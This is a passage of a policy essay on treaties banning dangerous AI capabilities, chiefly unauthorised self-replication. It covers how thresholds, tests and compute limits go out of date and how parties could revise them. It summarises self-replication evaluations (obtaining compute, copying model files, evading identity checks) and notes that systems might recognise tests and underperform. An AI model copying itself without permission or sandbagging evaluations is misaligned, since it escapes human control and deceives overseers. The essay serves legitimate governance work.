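- release uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure;
- deploy systems that help people to develop weapons of mass destruction;
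- build systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation;
- build systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

The campaign calls for a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. Its suggested steps are more modest than its deadline implies, because governments would only have invited or launched negotiations by the end of 2026.

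Governments have since produced several texts, none of which sets a specific prohibition. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes an institution that would convene states over capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published the statement on 21 September 2026. They suggest that the institution could also set standards and enable verification, but do not say which capabilities they mean. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

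Three days later the campaigners narrowed their request. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". The organisations complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want a common threshold that outsiders verify. They do not propose who would decide that self-improvement had become safe, or set a deadline for that decision. A temporary limit that leaves these questions open can last a long time, as the whaling moratorium has.

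Both governments and companies made commitments in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, and developers promised to create ways to interrupt their systems. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain as governments that signed at the launch. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he also wanted to make accepting the principles a condition of market access, which would give companies a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did for states.

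On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit text as a political appeal and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Two days later, a UN committee voted only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons had also missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for opening treaty negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

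### Four layers of a ban on self-replication

The campaign's example on self-replication covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A treaty implementing the replication part would have four layers. The periods in the last column are rough judgments.

| Layer | Possible wording | What makes it go out of date | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
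| Prohibited outcome | An AI system copies itself to another computer without a person's permission | Disputes about what counts as a copy or as permission | Decades |
| Covered systems | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Cheaper training, and better tools around the model | A few years |
| Measurable threshold | The system completes every step of copying itself in at least half of its attempts | New evidence about which abilities are dangerous | A few years |
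| Test | A fixed set of simulated tasks | Near-perfect scores, or tasks that leak into training data | Months |

The prohibited outcome is the part of a red line least likely to go out of date because, like the ban on biological weapons, it does not depend on a technique. It would still be unclear whether some cases count as unauthorised copying. For example, a system might train a smaller model to imitate it and start that model on a rented server, or a user might tell an agent to keep a website running "whatever it takes" and the agent might copy itself to a second machine. The parties could settle such cases by agreeing on an interpretation, without changing the text.

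The red line needs the other three layers because it includes the words "capable of". If the treaty banned only the act of unauthorised copying, inspectors could investigate incidents without having to predict what a system might do. But an investigation could come too late if the copies were hard to find and delete. A ban on the capability applies earlier, but it also covers systems that nobody has misused. An agent that can rent a server, move files and install software already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself, and companies want agents that can do this work. The prematurity objection is strongest here, because a badly chosen threshold could prohibit ordinary computer administration.

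Rules on the use of AI often avoid this difficulty. The proposed ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons would apply as clearly to a very simple program as to an advanced model, so inspectors would not need to measure the program's abilities.

Defining the covered systems is hard because a company can improve a system without changing the underlying model. It can give the model better tools, more time to work on a problem, or software that organises its notes. *Position* (2026) argues that rules aimed at models may achieve less as such improvements become more important. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context. A regulator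 who tested only the first system would have badly underestimated the second. Covering the whole system solves this problem, but every major change to the tools could then require a new assessment.

Drafters can define the threshold as a capability or a level of risk. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines capability thresholds as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risks unless developers take precautions. A risk threshold might instead require that a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe stay below one in 10,000, a limit that could stay the same for decades. But the Forum points out that setting such limits is much harder for AI than for established industries, because there is little historical data and systems may fail in new ways. A precise risk limit is of little use if one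 competent expert estimates a system's risk at one in a million and another estimates it at one in a hundred.

Some of the campaign's examples suggest a compromise, because they compare AI with something else instead of fixing a score. The persuasion line refers to abilities beyond those of human experts, and the hacking line to systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The hacking threshold would rise automatically as defenders got better, though somebody would still have to measure how fast AI systems exploit flaws and how fast defenders repair them.

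### When two tests give opposite answers

Researchers have tested for self-replication and reached very different conclusions. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, access to their own files and told them to replicate. The Meta model produced a live, separate copy in 50% of trials and the Alibaba model in 90%.

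In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *RepliBench*, which divides AI self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power, stealing a model's files and keeping a copy running. It tests these steps with 20 families of tasks. In 15 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 families. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

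Both findings can be correct, because the Fudan researchers showed that a model could copy files it already had access to, while the British tests measured whether a model could keep itself running when companies guard those files and charge for servers. A treaty that prohibited "self-replication" without choosing between these tests would leave governments arguing over whether developers had crossed the line in 2024. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, experts in an earlier forecast thought that systems might spread autonomously across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

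### Measuring systems that improve every few months

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how long a task can take them before a model succeeds on only 50% of attempts. By METR's estimates, this "time horizon" was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

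The horizon's doubling time depends on the period and the success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly seven months since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks a model completes 80% of the time.

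Suppose the parties to a treaty set a threshold at tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work, when the best systems can manage 10-hour tasks. Systems would reach the threshold after the length of task they can manage doubles four times. That would take about 12 months at METR's recent rate, 17 months at the British rate and 28 months at the older, slower rate. Even the longest of these is well short of a five-year interval between review conferences.

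Nobody could measure that crossing reliably with METR's current tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people must spend days or weeks completing each one so that METR knows how long it takes.

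Other tests have gone out of date in a similar way. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and six months later GPT-6 Astra reached the scores above. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated. The 5% and 97.6% scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

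A system that scores highly on a test may not be able to do the same thing outside it. Test tasks have clear instructions and answers that researchers can mark, whereas an AI system trying to spread across the internet would face security staff working to stop it. These results are therefore stronger evidence that tests go out of date than that AI systems are about to cross any particular red line.

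An outdated test can widen or narrow a treaty's scope without a vote. If nearly every new system passes an easy replication test, a treaty that names this test will cover far more systems than its drafters intended. If developers train their systems to do badly on the test, or the systems learn to recognise it and underperform, the treaty will cover fewer. It would therefore be a mistake to name a specific test in a treaty's main text, even the best one available.

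### How a compute threshold decays

Regulators often use training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, to decide which models a rule covers. They can estimate it before training starts, without testing a finished model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls it a workable proxy for the most advanced models but says definitions must change over time and focus on capabilities.

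The difficulty is that developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs:

*C ÷ gᵗ*

The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Years later | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
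|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the original compute after just over two years. If it improves sixfold a year, this takes about 15 months. After five years, the original threshold is 243 times too high at the slower rate and 7,776 times too high at the faster one.

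The true rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which over five years gives a reduction of about 4,000-fold at the fast end and about 20-fold at the slow end. They used data up to 2023 and measured how well models predicted text, so the rate for a specific dangerous ability could be different. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, which would make a small developer catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

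Drafters could make the threshold fall automatically, for instance by dividing it by three every year. If that rate is right, the rule would keep covering the capability that worried them at the start, but it would soon apply to small laboratories and universities, most of whose models would be harmless. If the parties instead want to cover only the few most advanced models, they would have to raise the threshold as companies spend more on training, because a fixed one would cover too many. They need to choose between these aims before they can say whether the threshold is out of date.

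### How the European Union revises its AI rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) already includes procedures for revising some of these layers. It is binding law in 27 countries, and a permanent executive, the European Commission, administers it. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission cannot change the list itself, because that takes new legislation passed by both bodies.

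Article 51 makes the compute threshold easier to change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities serious enough for extra safety duties if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission can change this number, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change.
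2. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
3. If neither objects, the change enters into force.

Parliament can block the change by a majority of all its members, and the Council can block it by a qualified majority. This is close to tacit acceptance, except that the Commission starts the process and a single government cannot opt out. The Commission's power to make such changes runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. The yearly assessment of banned practices continues only as long as the Commission has this power.

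The threshold also creates only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose the risks the rule addresses, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it, including after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. A threshold set ten times too high therefore does less harm than it would in a rule based on compute alone, provided the Commission notices the risky models below it.

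Under Article 51, raising the threshold is no harder than lowering it. But the Act requires more evidence to remove a use from its list of high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, than to add one. The Commission can add a use in the areas the Act already covers if that use is at least as risky as those on the list. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. The CITES rules on downlisting similarly require more evidence to loosen controls than to tighten them.

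Legislators can still loosen the Act directly, as they did in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the main duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed postponement because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The package also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

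The new bans tightened the Act, but the delay weakened it by postponing companies' duties for 12 to 16 months. The delay may have been sensible, since it is hard to comply with a rule before anyone has worked out what it requires. But legislators had to accept or reject both changes in a single final vote, even if they wanted only the bans. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first postponed duties were originally due to apply.

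## Revising AI red lines without weakening them: the mechanisms compared

Tests and compute limits for AI can go out of date within months or a few years, so an early red line needs a procedure that lets states revise it quickly. The reply to the prematurity objection has four steps:

1. States can correct mistakes in an early rule.
2. They can do so before the mistakes cause serious harm.
3. They will not use the same power to weaken the rule.
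4. The risk of a mistake is therefore no reason to wait.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that waiting could leave less room for effective action, but it does not propose a procedure for revising the lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a more detailed case against waiting in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, that governments can restrict training more easily than they can control a system that already exists, and that AI chips will become harder to track as they spread.

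AI researchers disagree about red lines. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development". Another said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

### Do states correct early mistakes?

Treaty parties often strengthen a rule that turns out to be too weak. Parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced a 50% cut in CFCs with a ban, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals. In both cases they could change a technical list or timetable by vote, without ratification.

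But people who call a red line premature mostly fear that it will be too strict, and there are fewer examples of states correcting rules that are too strict than rules that are too weak. CITES parties relaxed controls on the Guadalupe fur seal and the saiga antelope after the animals recovered, and parties to the Montreal Protocol granted exemptions for asthma inhalers. The International Whaling Commission, however, kept its catch limits at zero even after its scientists had developed a way to set cautious ones. States seem able to relax a strict rule only while they still agree on its aim.

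An AI treaty could face the same problem. A government might support a limit on AI agents because it fears losing control of them, and later defend that limit because the agents are replacing its workers. Proof that the agents were safe would then do little to change its position.

### Do corrections come in time?

The table compares the main devices on the four questions and on delay. It leaves out scientific panels, which can only advise.

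| Device | Who may start a change? | What vote does it need? | Same vote to tighten and loosen? | What if nobody agrees? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Usually any party | Varies, then ratification | Usually | Old text stays | Years; almost ten for HFCs |
| Review conference | Any party | Consensus | Yes | Old rule stays | Up to five years until the next one |
| Ozone adjustment | Any party | Two thirds, including majorities of developing and of developed countries | Yes | Agreed timetable continues | About 12 months |
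| Ship safety rules | Any party | Two thirds in committee, then too few objections to block it | Yes | Old rule stays | Usually 18 to 24 months |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any party | No objection to a Council recommendation, or two thirds of the Conference | Yes | Old schedules stay | About 12 months unopposed; 20 for Novichok agents |
| CITES appendices | Any party | Two thirds | Yes, but loosening needs more evidence | Old listing stays | About 8 months, plus up to three years' wait for a conference |
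| Whaling limits | Any member | Three quarters | Yes | Zero limit stays | About three months after the vote |
| Sunset clause | Nobody has to | Agreement to renew | No, because ending the rule needs no vote | Rule ends | Set in advance |

The 12 months for an ozone adjustment cover the notice periods before and after the meeting. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time and almost 33,000-fold in the five years between review conferences. If AI systems can complete 12-hour tasks today, after five years they could complete tasks that would take a person nearly 200 years of full-time work.

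That last figure is a rough projection. It assumes that the recent rate will continue for five years, although shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress and AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. It also assumes that progress on software tasks carries over to the ability a treaty restricts, such as self-replication. But the comparison does not depend on the exact rate. With a doubling time of seven months, systems would still improve about 380-fold between review conferences, and a little over threefold in 12 months.

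A treaty that can change its thresholds only at conferences held every five years will almost certainly change them too slowly. The Montreal Protocol's procedure might be fast enough for a threshold with some safety margin, but not for a test that developers can master in six months.

### Do states use the power to revise to weaken a rule?

States have seldom voted to weaken the treaties described here, although most of the procedures would have let them. They have more often weakened rules in other ways. The United States and Russia let New START expire, Japan left the whaling convention, and parties to the Montreal Protocol approved exemptions for methyl bromide.

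This is only partly reassuring. Some chemical companies profited from stricter limits on CFCs because they sold the substitutes, whereas most leading AI companies would profit from looser limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing an agreement, whether or not they have dealt with the danger the condition is meant to address. He adds that others might work just as hard to keep the restrictions after they stop being useful. An AI treaty therefore needs a rule that makes loosening harder than tightening but still possible.

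The strength of the reply to the prematurity objection depends on how the treaty can be changed. The reply is fairly strong if states can change the technical parts by vote within a year, and need more votes and better evidence to loosen them than to tighten them. If every change requires consensus at a conference held every five years, opponents are right to worry that states will be stuck with their first guess.

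### What the existing AI drafts provide

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues as one example of how governments could prohibit superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

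The draft provides several ways to change these numbers:

- **Ordinary changes.** A technical body tests new models and proposes changes to the thresholds. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, oversees it, and either country can veto a change.
- **Emergency changes.** The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change ends after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
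- **Amendments.** The Council can amend the main text by consensus. Other parties can only send it recommendations.
- **Reviews.** All parties may attend a review conference every three years.

The agreement has no end date. A country can leave by citing extraordinary events and giving 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other parties could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

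Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also makes them harder to tighten. If the technical body lowers a limit in an emergency and one of the two governments disagrees, the old limit returns after a month. Two governments can agree more easily than 190, but this advantage will shrink if the Council admits more members. The draft also lets two countries rewrite the treaty for everyone else, which goes well beyond what a majority can do under the Montreal Protocol.

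The draft also restricts research into better training methods, to keep its thresholds from going out of date. If this worked, the parties would have to revise the thresholds less often. But enforcing the restriction is harder than the measurement problem it replaces, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can improve an algorithm.

A similar draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has different voting rules. Under Article XIV, a majority of an Executive Council can approve technical changes, but a single party can defeat an amendment to the main text by voting against it. If the Council recommends a proposal to the parties, it passes unless one of them rejects it within 90 days. Under Article III, a conference of all parties elects the Council and revises the annexes on the Council's recommendation.

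Under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, two thirds of the Council must agree before the treaty's agency can exempt an activity, such as developing medical technology, from the training limit. A simple majority can apparently raise the limit itself. If so, relaxing the rule for everyone would be easier than making one exception, which is probably a drafting mistake.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built leading AI data centre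 so far took about four months, and members might need to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

None of the treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. He grades a fixed time limit high on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy, because the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. He grades progress in safety research high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. His recommendation tries to combine the two, but it has a serious weakness. If the parties disagree about both the conditions and the extension, the limits end, so a state that wants them to end has a reason to disagree.

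Other proposals emphasise frequent review. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have states review their limit after one year and at least yearly after that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites measures that let an agency revise a compute threshold, including the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and a Californian bill. The American examples provide no evidence of how well this works, because California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

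### A combined rule for self-replication

Suppose that 90 states, including the United States and China, want to ban AI systems from copying themselves without permission. They could combine features of several treaties:

- **The main text bans a purpose.** Nobody may build or run an AI system in order to make it copy itself without human permission, whatever method it uses. Nobody may deploy a system that exceeds the threshold in the annex. States can change this text only by an ordinary amendment.
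- **An annex contains the technical details.** It defines the systems covered, the threshold and the tests. At first, a system exceeds the threshold if it completes every step of copying itself in at least half of its attempts.
- **Tightening the annex takes two thirds of the votes**, or 60 if all 90 states vote. No state has to ratify the change.
- **Loosening it takes three quarters of the votes, or 68, and a published scientific finding.** A panel must conclude that the change would not make unauthorised copying significantly more likely. Members who disagree publish their reasons.
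- **The head of the treaty's agency can tighten the annex for 90 days in an emergency.** The parties must vote within that time on whether to keep the change.
- **The parties review the annex every year.** They must vote on any change the panel recommends. If they cannot agree, the existing rule continues.

The parties meet every six months. A proposal must reach them 60 days before a meeting, and a change enters into force 60 days after the vote. An ordinary change therefore takes from four months, if its sponsor just meets the deadline for the next meeting, to ten months, if the sponsor just misses it. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it would double between one and two and a half times before the change took effect.

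The requirement to vote each year corrects a flaw in the whaling moratorium, whose review clause did not make members vote on the scientists' recommendations. Governments could still reject a sensible change, but they would have to do so in public.

### Three tests of the combined rule

**The threshold is too low.** Suppose the test checks only whether a system can copy files to an unprotected server. Ordinary agents that move company websites between servers soon pass it, so the treaty bans them. The panel finds that the danger comes from systems that can also get past identity checks and pay for their own servers, and it recommends a harder test. If 70 states agree, the ban on the ordinary agents ends 60 days later. If only 65 agree, the proposal fails by three votes and these harmless agents stay banned, although the panel and most governments want to allow them.

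That is the drawback of making a rule hard to loosen. The parties could reduce it by letting two thirds of them exempt a named product for one year. They would also need to cap the number of exemptions. Otherwise, 60 states could exempt one product after another without ever needing the 68 votes required to loosen the rule.

**The threshold is too high.** Suppose a new system completes every step in 30% of its attempts. It is legal because the threshold is 50%, but if each attempt is independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The head of the agency immediately lowers the threshold to 1%, which limits that chance to about 10% for any legal system. The new threshold stays if 62 states vote to keep it, but if only 55 do, the old one returns after 90 days.

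Even an immediate correction may come too late if the developer has already published the model's files. Governments cannot recall every copy, so they would have to control how people use the model as well as how companies train new ones. The parties therefore have good reason to start with a strict threshold, since products it keeps off the market can still go on sale once the threshold is relaxed. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the computing used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

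Suppose 80 states vote to tighten the threshold and the United States votes against. The change still legally binds the United States, but if it ignores the change or leaves the treaty, the new threshold will have no effect in the country with the most computing power for AI.

An opt-out would have the same effect, and a veto would let one government stop the change for everybody. A better compromise would let an objecting state delay the change for one year, during which it must obey the old threshold and admit inspectors. After that it would have to comply with the new threshold or withdraw. A year is a long time in AI, but the delay would keep the state inside the treaty while the others negotiated with it.

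No voting rule can force a powerful state to comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses chips with built-in enforcement devices, makes a similar point about countries that can manufacture their own chips. If such a country rejects a new threshold, it can start making chips without the devices. Its choice will depend on what it would lose by leaving the agreement, such as access to foreign markets or chipmaking equipment.

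### Objections to the combined rule

Major powers might refuse to join a treaty in which others can outvote them. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, early international organisations decided by unanimity because people believed that nobody could impose decisions on a state against its will. Later ones gave some states more votes than others, or required separate majorities in different groups of states. The parties to an AI treaty could similarly require a majority among the states with the most computing power. This would make joining easier for those states but tightening the red lines harder. If votes were proportional to computing power and one state had most of it, that state would have a veto. Giving each state in the group one vote would avoid this.

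States might also leave over a rule that is hard to loosen, as Japan left the whaling commission over the moratorium. The combined rule's exemptions and yearly vote reduce this risk but cannot remove it. If 23 of the 90 states oppose AI agents on principle, they can block every attempt to loosen the rule, as opponents of whaling have done. Drafters could lower the threshold for loosening to 70%, or 63 votes, which would make blocking harder but leave less protection against pressure from industry. I would rather accept some states leaving than use the same threshold for tightening and loosening, because a mistaken relaxation may be impossible to reverse.

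Companies could influence the scientific panel, since many of the people who understand advanced AI work for them or hope to. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, says that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but much of the evidence will then come from companies. Under the combined rule, a panel that favoured industry could not loosen a red line by itself, because 68 governments would still have to agree. A panel hostile to AI could do more damage by refusing to publish a finding that the evidence supported. The parties should therefore be able to ask a second group of experts to review a refusal.

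A red line that changes every year may also lose its moral force. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and a threshold that falls from 50% to 1% does not sound like such a prohibition. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Frequent changes would make them more sophisticated but perhaps less trusted. Keeping the numbers in an annex helps, because the public can remember a ban on unauthorised self-copying without knowing the current test. Changes to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, did not make chemical weapons more acceptable.

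Voluntary standards can change faster than a treaty, since a company can rewrite its safety policy in a day. The *Global Call* cites policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early versions of red lines. OpenAI, for example, promises in its policy to "halt further development" above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company decides which safeguards are adequate, and it can loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it. Treaty parties could still draw new tests and thresholds from company policies and adopt the ones that work.

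### Accepting an expiry date to get an agreement

A sunset clause is a poor way to keep an AI ban up to date, because states would have to renew the ban when AI systems were much more powerful and valuable than when they signed. But some governments may refuse to sign anything permanent, as happened in the NPT negotiations, and a five-year ban on self-replicating AI would be better than no ban if those were the only choices. It would also give governments time to build an inspection system and find out which tests work.

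If negotiators have to accept an expiry date, they can limit the damage in three ways. They can let a majority of the parties renew the treaty, as the NPT did, so that 46 of the 90 states could extend it. They can hold the vote a year before the treaty expires, which leaves time for a second attempt. They can also apply the expiry date only to the annex, so that deliberately building a self-copying system would remain illegal even if the parties failed to renew the annex's threshold.
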